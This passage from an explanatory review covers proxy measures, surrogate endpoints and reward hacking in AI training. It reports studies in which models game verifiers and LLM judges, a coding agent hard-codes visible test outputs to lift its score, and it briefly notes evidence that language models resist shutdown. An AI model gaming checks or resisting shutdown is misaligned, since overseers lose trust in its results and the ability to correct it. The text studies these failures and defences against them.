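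They illustrate this with 190 patients who were losing their sight to macular degeneration. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart after six months, and the true endpoint was losing at least three lines after a year. The drug, interferon-α, turned out to be harmful and multiplied the odds of the true endpoint by 1.93. Adjusting for the surrogate reduced this figure to 1.44, which was no longer statistically significant, so the surrogate passed the test.

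However, the adjusted result implies a 90 per cent interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.7, so a large effect that bypasses the surrogate is still possible. Buyse and Molenberghs also estimate the share of the drug's effect that the surrogate explains, a measure that Freedman and colleagues proposed. The estimate is 45 per cent, but its 95 per cent interval runs from −30 to 435 per cent. With ten times as many patients and the same proportions, the interval would run from 22 to 75 per cent, and Buyse and Molenberghs would conclude that the surrogate was incomplete.

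An equivalence test on the adjusted effect would be stricter, but it would need large trials or many smaller ones. Researchers want surrogates mainly to avoid such trials, so this requirement makes surrogates less appealing. Buyse and Molenberghs note that nobody would need the surrogate if the treatment's effect on the true endpoint were already known precisely.

They also construct a case in which the condition holds exactly but the surrogate still misleads. The surrogate has three levels, at which the risk of the outcome is 20, 50 and 80 per cent. Of 500 untreated patients, 50 are at the low-risk level, 300 at the middle level and 150 at the high-risk level. For 500 treated patients, the numbers are 150, 100 and 250. The treatment changes the surrogate, but 280 patients in each group have the outcome, because the reduction in risk for some exactly offsets the increase for others. Prentice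 had excluded such cases by assumption.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline, calls the criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". A study of Alzheimer's disease shows one reason. In *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026) tested whether the drug solanezumab affected cognitive decline through its effect on amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain. They tried several reasonable ways of measuring the variables and adjusting for patients' characteristics. The estimated effect through amyloid was always close to zero, which isn't surprising for a drug that had shown no benefit, but the width of the confidence interval varied by a factor of up to 17. An analyst who chose among these analyses after seeing the results might be able to make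 the same equivalence test pass or fail, so the analysis, like the margin, should be fixed in advance.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can make the true endpoint worse even when it improves a surrogate that improves the true endpoint. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox and showed that several existing criteria allow it.

The arrhythmia drugs fit this pattern if suppressing extra beats is beneficial in itself, with the harm coming from something else the drugs do. But the paradox can also occur when a treatment acts only through the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate has levels 0, 1 and 2, with survival rates of 50, 90 and 95 per cent. Without treatment, everyone is at level 1 and 90 per cent survive. The treatment moves 40 per cent of patients down to 0 and 60 per cent up to 2. The average level rises from 1 to 1.2, but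 survival falls to

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 95% = 77%.

Prentice's condition holds here, because survival depends only on the surrogate. A higher surrogate level is also better for every patient. The average level is misleading because falling from 1 to 0 lowers survival by 40 percentage points, while rising from 1 to 2 raises it by only 5. This doesn't contradict Prentice's definition, which concerns whether the treatment has an effect, not whether the effect is good or bad. Similarly, a school that tracks only its average score can fail to notice that a policy helps strong students slightly and harms weak ones a great deal.

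### When the records are misleading

A trial randomizes patients' treatment but not their surrogate levels. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's model ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate level is therefore different from setting the level experimentally.

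To see why, suppose a school assigns tutoring at random and half the students are motivated. Tutoring and motivation each add one mark. A student's understanding equals her mark, plus one more unit if she is motivated. Among students with one mark, the tutored ones are all unmotivated and have an understanding of 1, while the untutored ones are all motivated and have an understanding of 2. Tutoring therefore seems to lower understanding by one unit when we compare students with the same mark, although it actually raises each tutored student's understanding by one unit.

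Common causes can also hide a real loss. Suppose that, at the same mark, drilling past papers leaves students with one unit less understanding than studying the subject. If the students who choose past papers also read more history at home, and the reading adds one unit, the two groups will look the same in the school's records. A policy that makes everyone drill past papers would then cause a loss that no one could have predicted from the records. Matched pairs avoid this problem because the researcher makes the change and keeps everything else about the project the same.

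Records also can't show the effect of a coordinate that never varied. Data from patients who have never taken encainide can show that arrhythmia predicts death, but not what else encainide does, however many patients there are. If every project in a school's records is the student's own work, the records can't show what happens to quality at a fixed score when students start buying projects. Before calling a direction indifferent, we should check that the data include substantial movement along it, and otherwise treat it as undecided.

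### When matched pairs are misleading

A small change may be harmless even if a larger one in the same direction isn't. Suppose replacing d explained steps with sources lowers a project's quality by 0.2d² points. One replacement lowers quality by 0.2 points, far less than the margin of 3, but ten lower it by 20. The test should therefore include changes as large as the ones an optimiser could make. It should also include some intermediate sizes, because a loss can appear at one size and disappear at a larger one.

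The average difference can also be zero because gains and losses cancel. Suppose putting the conclusion first improves half the projects by 6 points and worsens the other half by 6. With 96 pairs and an overall standard deviation of 10, this direction still has about an 80 per cent chance of passing.

The spread of the differences can reveal the problem. If the examiner rates unchanged projects twice and the repeat ratings differ with a standard deviation of 8 points, the change must account for the remaining standard deviation of √(10² − 8²) = 6 points. We can then look for the kinds of projects the change harms, such as those with weak arguments, and test them separately.

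The examiner is harder to check, because her rating is also a proxy and has its own kernel. Suppose a student replaces real sources with invented ones. If the examiner doesn't look up the sources, her rating stays the same, as does the checklist score. This direction will pass an equivalence test, and using more pairs will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The same can happen when an AI model does the grading.

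One way to find such blind spots is to plant pairs of projects that we know differ in how well they meet the goal. If the examiner rates projects with invented sources as highly as the honest originals, we can't use her ratings to show that a direction is indifferent when moving along it might involve inventing sources. We can then give her a library catalogue and more time, or add a second examiner who checks different things. Some losses take time to appear, such as students forgetting the subject by the summer, so we have to retest the students later.

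Planted pairs reveal only the blind spots that someone thought to look for. If every available assessor overlooks the same loss, adding more pairs will not reveal it.

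## What do experiments on AI reward models and graders show?

An examiner's rating may miss the same flaws as the score it is used to check. Researchers who train AI models can partly avoid this problem by choosing tasks with a definite right answer, such as arithmetic. They can then record both the grader's score, which training raises, and the number of correct answers.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising a language model against a score: changing its weights, selecting among its answers and rewriting its prompt. For all three, the sign of overoptimisation is that the proxy rises from one step to the next while an independent measure of the task falls, as in the later part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

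Wahi warns against replacing these two numbers with the gap between them, because the gap depends on the units and the zero point of the proxy. Suppose a reward model's score rises from 2 to 5 while accuracy falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The gap grows from 1.4 to 4.5. If we divide the score by ten, it still rises while accuracy falls, but the gap goes from −0.4 to 0, which looks like perfect agreement. Subtracting the starting gap removes the effect of the zero point but not of the units.

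None of the three methods is always the safest. Wahi calculates the true reward for a case with five possible answers and a starting value of 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor answers, best-of-n selection eventually lowers true reward towards 0.10, as in the earlier example with a rare bad output, while a limited adjustment representing a prompt change raises it to 0.60. But when the proxy overrates a common bad answer, the same kind of adjustment lowers true reward to 0.04. These are exact calculations, and Wahi reports no new experiments on language models.

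Two graders may disagree because at least one is wrong or because they measure different things. To establish a substantive direction, we need two attainable outcomes with the same proxy score, and good reason to believe that one serves the goal better. The researchers who ran the experiments below didn't analyse them in terms of kernels, so interpreting them that way goes beyond the researchers' claims.

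### A verifier that checks two digits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, designed a task where we know exactly what the grader misses. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), an automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. A small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. An answer was correct only if every digit was right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint that began with wrong digits but ended in the right two, so copying it earned the full reward.

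The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. They then trained it for 20 rounds with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the trained model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

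A correct answer and a copied hint both earn a reward of 1, so switching from one to the other doesn't change the reward and is in the kernel. This direction is substantive because only the correct answer does the task. The rules determine the right answer, so the result doesn't depend on a second grader's opinion.

Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This verifier never rejects a correct answer, so the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.7 and q from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward goes up, but the share of correct answers falls from 0.30 to 0.28.

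Moya and colleagues also derive when q grows. Let G, H and N stand for correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability with respect to the model's parameters. If training follows the gradient of p exactly, q grows whenever

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The term with q is never negative. If the gradients stay the same, it grows as wrong answers become more common, so the errors can reinforce themselves. The other term is positive if the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over correct ones. If this second term is negative enough, q falls.

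The starting point therefore matters, as it did in Neth's worked example. In a simpler simulation, reward and correctness both rose when 10 per cent of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout.

The language model experiment shows how training can amplify an error. It can't show how often models discover such errors by themselves, because the researchers put the hint in the prompt and fine-tuned the model on copies of it.

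### Why the training record isn't enough

Without checking the early digits, no one could tell that anything was wrong with this training run, even if they saw every prompt, answer, reward and gradient. Moya and colleagues prove this for any fixed verifier. The training process never uses the correct labels, so it would produce the same record whatever those labels were.

If the answers were lottery tickets and only the last two digits decided the prize, changing the early digits would be an indifferent direction. The training record would be the same, but 99.4 per cent of the answers would be as good as perfect.

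A method that uses only this record therefore cannot guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking the loss of correct ones. If we swap the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the accepted answers, an update that removed wrong answers before the swap removes correct ones after it.

Audits provide the missing information by showing whether particular accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues calculate a change in the model's parameters that makes the audited errors less likely, then remove the part that would affect the acceptance rate. The remaining change is a small move in the proxy's kernel, which means that, to a first approximation, it doesn't change the total probability of acceptance. Any probability that accepted wrong answers lose therefore goes to accepted correct ones.

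With this correction, 97.2 per cent of test answers were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2 per cent when they audited a quarter of them. The guarantee assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and that the audits cover the errors the model makes. The experiment suggests that auditing only some of the accepted answers can be enough, at least when all the errors are of the same kind.

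### Judges without an answer key

When no automatic check is available, developers often use another language model as the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems, pairing them with eight judges in 12 combinations. The judges saw each problem and the proposed solution, but not the reference answer. Wang measured accuracy against the reference answers on 200 problems kept out of training.

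| Judge | Model in training | Answers the judge accepts, before and after | Correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points at any stage in any of the 12 combinations.

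Wang repeated the training with the reference answers as the reward. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards caused its earlier failure to improve. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so we can learn little about the best judges from its flat accuracy under them. But the judges' rewards probably caused its fall to 2 or 9 per cent, because it ended at 32 per cent with the reference answers as the reward.

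The 7B judge accepted one solution that correctly finds that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41. It scored the solution 0.82 out of 1. The judge disagreed with the answer key here, but this doesn't establish a kernel direction, because the judge might have given the right total a higher score.

If we take the acceptance rate as the proxy, the averages in the table show that two ways of answering can have the same proxy score and very different accuracy. With the 1.5B judge, the untrained model has 68 per cent of its answers accepted and gets 33 per cent right. Suppose the trained model answers a random 68 per cent of the problems, and the rest get a wrong answer that the judge rejects. The judge still accepts 68 per cent of the answers, but only about 6 per cent are correct.

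The choice of independent measure can hide a failure like this. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy rose on the training problems but not on the held-out problems. The training answers were random samples, while for the held-out problems Wang always took the model's most likely next word. In the four combinations Wang checked, training had mostly made the random samples more like the answers the model already favoured, without detectably improving those answers.

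Models fooled judges less if the judges started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wang measured this ability by the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between this ability and how thoroughly the model eventually fooled the judge was −0.69 (95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size alone predicted poorly how easily a judge would be fooled. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of originally caught wrong answers that got past the judge after training ranged from 37 to 85 per cent.

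The study covers one kind of task, with two to four runs per combination and no penalty for moving away from the original model. The program that read the final answers also made mistakes, but too few to explain the largest falls. In a sample of 300 accepted answers that it had marked wrong, it was mistaken about 5.7 per cent.

### Visible and hidden tests

Developers often judge coding agents, AI systems that write and revise programs on their own, by whether their code passes a set of tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave such agents 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a written specification and tests of individual features. Hidden tests used the same features together, as a real user would. The researchers defined the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden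 ones.

The visible tests for a database check separately whether it can join tables, group rows and filter results, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. Agents often wrote separate pieces of code for each feature, and these pieces couldn't share information. One such database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones.

For every task, Zhao and colleagues supply a reference program that passes all the tests, so it has the same visible score as this database but does much better on the hidden tests. This establishes a substantive direction, provided the hidden tests require only what the specification asks for, as Zhao and colleagues say. The 35 per cent figure is rough because this task has only 11 hidden tests.

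Unlike the database, an example from a C compiler task shows optimisation making a result worse. During one search, an agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because of its higher visible score. This rise in the visible score alongside a fall in the hidden score is Wahi's sign of overoptimisation within a single run.

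A compiler that people had developed with an AI model passed every program in a large standard test suite and 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests, but only 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so rejecting invalid ones had no effect on the score. Rejecting invalid programs is also a substantive direction, but the result isn't evidence that the compiler got worse at it, since nobody showed that an earlier version had been better.

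The gap tended to be larger on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile, which describes the most severe cases, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the reference program's length. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Most of the short tasks used Python, while almost all the long ones used C, so the trend may partly reflect the language or the type of program.

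The gap reflects both what the agents can't see and how hard the task is. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. If the only problem were that agents couldn't see those tests, adding them should have narrowed the gap on both tasks. A small gap isn't always a good result, because a compiler that fails every test has a gap of zero.

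An earlier study in the paper's appendix shows how more optimisation can widen the difference between a proxy and an independent measure. Agents tried to speed up short programs for graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of each program by itself, and the independent measure was how fast an AI model trained when it used the program. The success rates on the two measures differed by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100.

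### When a score responds to the wrong thing

A grader can also have spurious directions, meaning that it responds to something that doesn't matter. Wahi reports that a new prompt made a system use its judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same.

Answer length is the best-known example in reward models. A correlation between length and score proves little, because longer answers may also be better. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated length from correctness in *One Bias After Another*. For each school maths question, they prepared a concise correct answer and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then asked a language model to make the correct answers wordier, which raised their average to 477 words.

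A reward model that scores only correctness should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is long or concise. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested failed this check. An older model picked the correct answer at chance level when that answer was concise, but usually picked it when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the bias toward long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

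This is close to the matched-pair procedure for testing a proxy, and it shows that rewording a correct answer can change its score. But rewording can also affect clarity, so length may not be the only cause of the change. Length is irrelevant to the goal only if the goal is correctness alone, and some users also want short answers.

Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by editing the model's internal representation of each answer, a list of numbers h. They averaged h separately over the long answers and the concise ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the length direction. Removing the component of h along this direction narrowed the gap between the two versions without lowering accuracy on concise answers.

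### HARVE

Some biases involve several directions at once. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) propose HARVE, a method that removes them together without retraining the model. It applies to reward models that compute the score as w·h, where w is a fixed list of weights.

Liu and colleagues assembled 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and a flawed one. The pairs covered 13 patterns of flaws, such as citing fake authorities or leaving out necessary caveats. For most pairs, lawyers prepared the good answer, an AI model added one flaw to create the other, and law students reviewed the results. The two answers in these pairs were almost the same length.

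For each reward model, the researchers chose three or four patterns on which it did badly. For each pattern, they took the training pairs in which the model had preferred the flawed answer, subtracted the good answer's h from the flawed one's, and averaged the differences. They then scaled each average to length 1, which gave one direction per pattern.

These directions can overlap, so subtracting them one by one could remove the same component twice. Singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions that span the same subspace. From these we get a matrix P that projects any vector onto the subspace, and the new weights are

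w_new = w − αPw,

where α is the strength of the edit. For any direction v in the subspace, w_new·v = (1 − α)(w·v). For example, if w = (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, α = 1 gives (0, 4) and α = 1.25 gives (−0.75, 4).

Setting α = 1 therefore adds these directions to the score's kernel. But Liu and colleagues used values from 1.10 to 2.50, so their edited models penalise what the original models rewarded.

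The table averages their results for the eight reward models. Each percentage is how often the model preferred the good answer. RM-Bench is a separate benchmark covering chat, code, maths and safety.

| Test | Before | After | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns the edit targeted | 62.3% | 86.2% | 0 of 8 |
| Other patterns | 79.9% | 80.9% | 3 of 8 |
| RM-Bench, hard set | 56.4% | 61.7% | 1 of 8 |

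The gains are about 24 points on the targeted patterns and 5.3 on RM-Bench. The paper's text gives 21.1 and 2.4, and says every model improved on the other patterns, but its detailed results contradict this. One model's gain of 20.7 points accounts for about half of the average improvement on RM-Bench. The researchers also considered RM-Bench when they chose α, so RM-Bench isn't a fully independent check.

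In each of these pairs, the reward model scores one answer higher and the reviewers prefer the other. Because the scores differ, the pairs alone don't establish a kernel direction. A fake citation may raise the score, but the answer has also lost real support. The average difference in h includes both changes, so the directions aren't purely spurious.

Liu and colleagues didn't use the edited reward models to train a language model, so their results can't show whether a language model would learn during training to exploit other errors.

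### When a length penalty changes something else

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a correction during training by subtracting a length penalty from the reward model's score. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with GRPO, and its answers became shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed about the same. When they trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

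Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. That is plausible, because Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model favours direct answers over hedged ones. But shorter answers also have less room for caveats and reasoning, so shortening alone could produce the same result.

Checking the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed the problem. If we estimate how strongly the score depends on length in that set and subtract that amount, the dependence in the set becomes zero by construction, but training then produces answers that the set doesn't contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can give identical results on the fixed set, even if we know the true quality of every answer in it. They surveyed 30 published corrections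 and found that none was reported with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart.

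## What can be done about a substantive direction?

Subtracting a length penalty from a reward model's score gives another single number, whose kernel is as large as before. Someone who knows what a proxy misses can instead measure it separately. Other remedies change the proxy over time, limit how far the optimiser can go, or use people's feedback to correct the proxy.

### Adding measures

Suppose outcomes have n coordinates and we use k linear measures. A move goes undetected only if it leaves all k measures unchanged, so it must satisfy k equations instead of one. If the measures are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the undetected moves form a kernel of n − k dimensions. Each independent measure therefore removes one dimension from the kernel, and a measure that is a weighted sum of the others removes none. Changes along the removed dimension may have been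 harmless, though. If the tutor starts recording the workbook's colour, the kernel shrinks, but the tutor still can't tell from the records that a student has swapped explanation for drill.

This works only while the measures stay separate. If a school tests exam skill and understanding, students at (50, 30) and (70, 10) get different results, but adding each student's two results gives both students 80 again. With a hundred coordinates, combining ten separate measures into a sum increases the number of blind dimensions from 90 to 99.

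Separate measures also let an employer change how an agent divides her effort, which a single bonus can't do. In the multitask model, if one test covers basic skills and another covers reasoning, the school can get any mix of the two by adjusting the bonus for each test.

Neth points out that even a set of proxies can miss a feature that nobody knows how to measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, such a feature still ends at its lowest possible value when the school maximises its scores.

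### A weighted sum or minimum requirements

A school with two measures still has to decide how to use them. In Neth's example, the goal is x + y and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If both features were measurable, the school could maximise a weighted sum of them, or it could maximise x and require y to stay above some minimum.

| Rule | Final state (x, y) | Goal x + y |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise x + y | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |
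| Maximise 9x + y | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
| Maximise x, with y at least 2 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| Maximise x, with y at least 3 | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 |
| Maximise x, with y at least 4 | (2, 4) | 6 |

The sum gives the best result when its weights match the goal, but a large error in the weights can make the result much worse. The minimum requirement needs no weights, and in this example any minimum between 2 and 4 leaves the goal at 6 or more. The optimiser gains nothing by raising y above the minimum, so y ends exactly there. The requirement limits how far the optimiser can move along the blind direction but doesn't remove that direction.

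A sum is right when a gain in one coordinate makes up for a loss in the other at any level, as with the two savings accounts. A minimum is better when nothing can make up for a shortfall. For example, a perfect score on road signs doesn't make it safe to license a driver who can't brake. Using a minimum where a sum would be right also causes mistakes. If a school requires 30 in each subject, a student with (90, 29) fails and one with (30, 30) passes.

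### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest replacing the proxy regularly, before it does harm. The choice of a new proxy depends on each feature's sensitivity, which is the extra utility it provides per extra unit of resources used. On their content platform, the resources used are the sum of the squares of the four features, which can be at most 100. A feature at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the features at the lowest levels are the most sensitive.

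In one version of the method, the proxy tracks the J most sensitive features. If these are strictly more sensitive than the rest and the robot is efficient, any small enough increase in the proxy also raises true utility, because resources move to features where they do more good. The designer has to update the proxy before the robot leaves the region where this holds, so the method requires the robot to change the world no faster than the designer can react.

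The guarantee no longer holds when the J + 1 most sensitive features are equally sensitive. With J = 2, this happens at (4, 4, 4, 7.2), where true utility is 19.2, below the maximum of 20.

Another version does reach the maximum. In this version, the proxy tracks only the most and least sensitive features, and the robot keeps all the others fixed. The table starts from the same point as the earlier calculation for this platform and assumes that the robot fully optimises each proxy before the designer replaces it.

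| Features in the proxy | Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | (5.48, 2, 5.48, 6) | 18.95 |
| Engagement and well-being | (5.48, 4.47, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | (5, 5, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best attainable outcome if utility is concave, cost is convex, and both are smooth. (Roughly, the returns to each feature never increase and its marginal cost never falls.) Utility rises in each round and can't exceed its maximum, so it must settle. If two features still had different sensitivities at that point, tracking the most and least sensitive ones would raise utility further. So the sensitivities must all be equal, and under these conditions a state that uses the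 whole budget and has equal sensitivities is the best.

Neth objects that the method requires too much knowledge. Any feature may need to enter the proxy at some point, so the designer must be able to measure all of them, and a designer who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Computing the sensitivities also requires measuring how true utility responds to each feature. The robot must also hold the remaining features fixed, which is hard if nobody can measure them.

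Neth also objects that the result relies on Compactness, which excludes utility functions with a lower limit. This seems less serious. Rescaling utility while preserving the order of states multiplies all the sensitivities at a given state by the same positive number, so the most and least sensitive features stay the same, and so does the path. If the method works for x + y + z, it also works for a version rescaled this way to lie between 0 and 1.

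### Stopping when the goal falls

Neth's own proposal requires less, because we only need to notice whether things are getting better or worse, not measure the goal or its sensitivities. We start with the best proxy we can think of and optimise it until the goal starts to fall. Then we stop, look for a better proxy and try again. The early stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues serves the same purpose, but uses a bound on the angle between the proxy and the goal instead of observations of the goal.

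The proposal can't guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, because the goal's value may fall from the first step. It also depends on timely information. In Neth's worked example, maximising x from (3, 3) changes the goal's value from 6 to 6.58, then 6, 5.17 and 4.25. Someone who sees each value immediately can stop at 6, no worse off than at the start. If each value arrives one step late, they stop at 5.17.

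Neth adds that the goal may fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy, such as a natural disaster, and that the cause can be hard to identify. A school might abandon a good exam because a flu epidemic set students back, or keep a bad one because better funding hides the damage. Institutions may also have legal reasons to keep a failing metric. People can stop an AI system only if it lets them switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist being switched off, although it is unclear how much of that behaviour is role-play.

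### Staying close to a base policy

The regularisation method of Laidlaw and colleagues relies on a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour, and doesn't require anyone to observe the goal during training. Let P and T be the proxy and true rewards, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Their correlation r is the average of P × T under that policy.

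Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent to maximise the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy:

J(π) − λ√χ².

Here J is the expected proxy reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is greater when r is lower. To calculate χ², let L be how often the new policy takes a given action in a given state, divided by how often the base policy does. Then χ² is the average of (L − 1)² under the base policy. It is zero if behaviour hasn't changed and infinite if the new policy does something the base policy never does.

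To see why such a penalty helps, we can split the true reward into two parts:

T = rP + √(1 − r²) N,

where N has a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with P under the base policy. N represents whatever the true reward contains that the proxy doesn't reflect. We can measure the average of P under a new policy, E[P], but we don't know N. In the worst case, N is low exactly where the new policy goes more often than the base policy. The improvement in true reward, in standard deviations, is then

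r E[P] − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − E[P]²).

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive this expression in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and train agents to maximise it. The agents therefore optimise for the worst case among true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. The expression has the same form as the worst-case objective of Karwowski and colleagues, with r in place of the cosine of the angle.

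Laidlaw and colleagues penalise every change in behaviour, including changes that raise the proxy. Subtracting E[P]² from their penalty leaves a penalty only on the part of the change that doesn't affect the proxy, which is movement in the kernel.

In the earlier example, the base policy chooses equally often among the outcomes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the proxy is x and the goal is x + y. The goal averages 1, and r is 0.87. Always choosing (1, 0) gives the same maximum proxy score as always choosing (1, 1), but the goal stays at 1 instead of rising to 2. Because the proxy scores are the same, the guaranteed improvement is zero for both policies. The highest guarantee comes from choosing these two outcomes equally often, which raises the goal to 1.5. This policy drops the outcome with the low proxy score and otherwise keeps the proportions of the base policy.

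If (2, −2) becomes available, both methods avoid it because the base policy never chose it. This prevents the loss described earlier, but they would also avoid (2, 2), even though choosing it would raise the goal to 4.

### How well the worst-case method worked

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on five simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, watering tomatoes in a small grid, and training a language model. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out the political downside of restrictions. In the language model task, a model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy and one with 8 billion supplied the true reward.

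The new method achieved a better worst-case reward than regularisation, which is unsurprising because it maximises that reward. Liu and colleagues describe its true reward only as competitive. A broader test used the traffic and pandemic tasks, with 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions for each of several correlation levels. Both methods beat the base policy on average, and the new one had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

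Some of the advantage came from better estimation. Both methods use a neural network to estimate L, and the original version of regularisation trained this network only briefly. When Liu and colleagues trained the network for longer, the regularised agents spent much less time in situations that the base policy never visits, and their worst-case reward improved. But longer training takes more computation, and halving the proven limit on the error takes about 16 times as many samples.

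Both methods also depend on r, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They note that the older method's value was chosen using the true reward, which wouldn't be possible in practice.

If the designer knows which features matter but not their weights, they can restrict the method to rewards that are weighted sums of those features. This makes the method less cautious and shows which weights would hurt the agent most, so the designer can check them. This version did best when the list of features was right, but it got worse when the true reward included a feature missing from the list. Its computing time also grows with the cube of the number of features.

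Liu and colleagues also tried an ensemble of several reward models on the language model task, but it improved only slightly on the base policy's true reward. One possible reason is that reward models with similar training share blind spots, so adding more of them removes few kernel dimensions.

### Repairing the reward from feedback

When the base policy is poor, staying close to it isn't much help. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such a policy for comparison instead. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction g, so that

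repaired reward = proxy + g.

In each round, an agent learns to maximise the current repaired reward. People then compare records of what it did with records of what the reference policy did, and say which they prefer. The method then fits g to all the preferences collected so far.

People's preferences alone don't determine g. Suppose the proxy gives the agent's behaviour 10 points and the reference policy's behaviour 6, but people prefer the reference policy's behaviour. The method could add 5 points to the reference policy's behaviour or subtract 5 from the agent's. Adding points would also reward any mistakes that the reference policy made, so the method is biased towards subtracting them from the agent's behaviour. Where the proxy already agrees with people, the method is biased towards keeping g close to zero. It relaxes both biases over time in case they are wrong for the task.

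Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the learned policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that people compare every relevant pair of records, never make mistakes, and judge each record by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. It also assumes that the repaired reward fits all their answers.

They tested the method on the same traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, with three runs for each. After two rounds of corrections, it clearly outperformed all the alternatives on every task except traffic, where it matched the best of them. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and the best version of Laidlaw and colleagues' regularisation. The method also worked with a randomly initialised reference policy, which would be a bad one to stay close to.

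The main weakness of these tests is that the preferences came from the true reward function, with some random errors, instead of from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting enough expert judgements would have cost too much. An insulin record covers 5,760 time steps, so a real doctor might overlook a harm in it, and the repair can't correct a loss that the person making the comparison doesn't notice.

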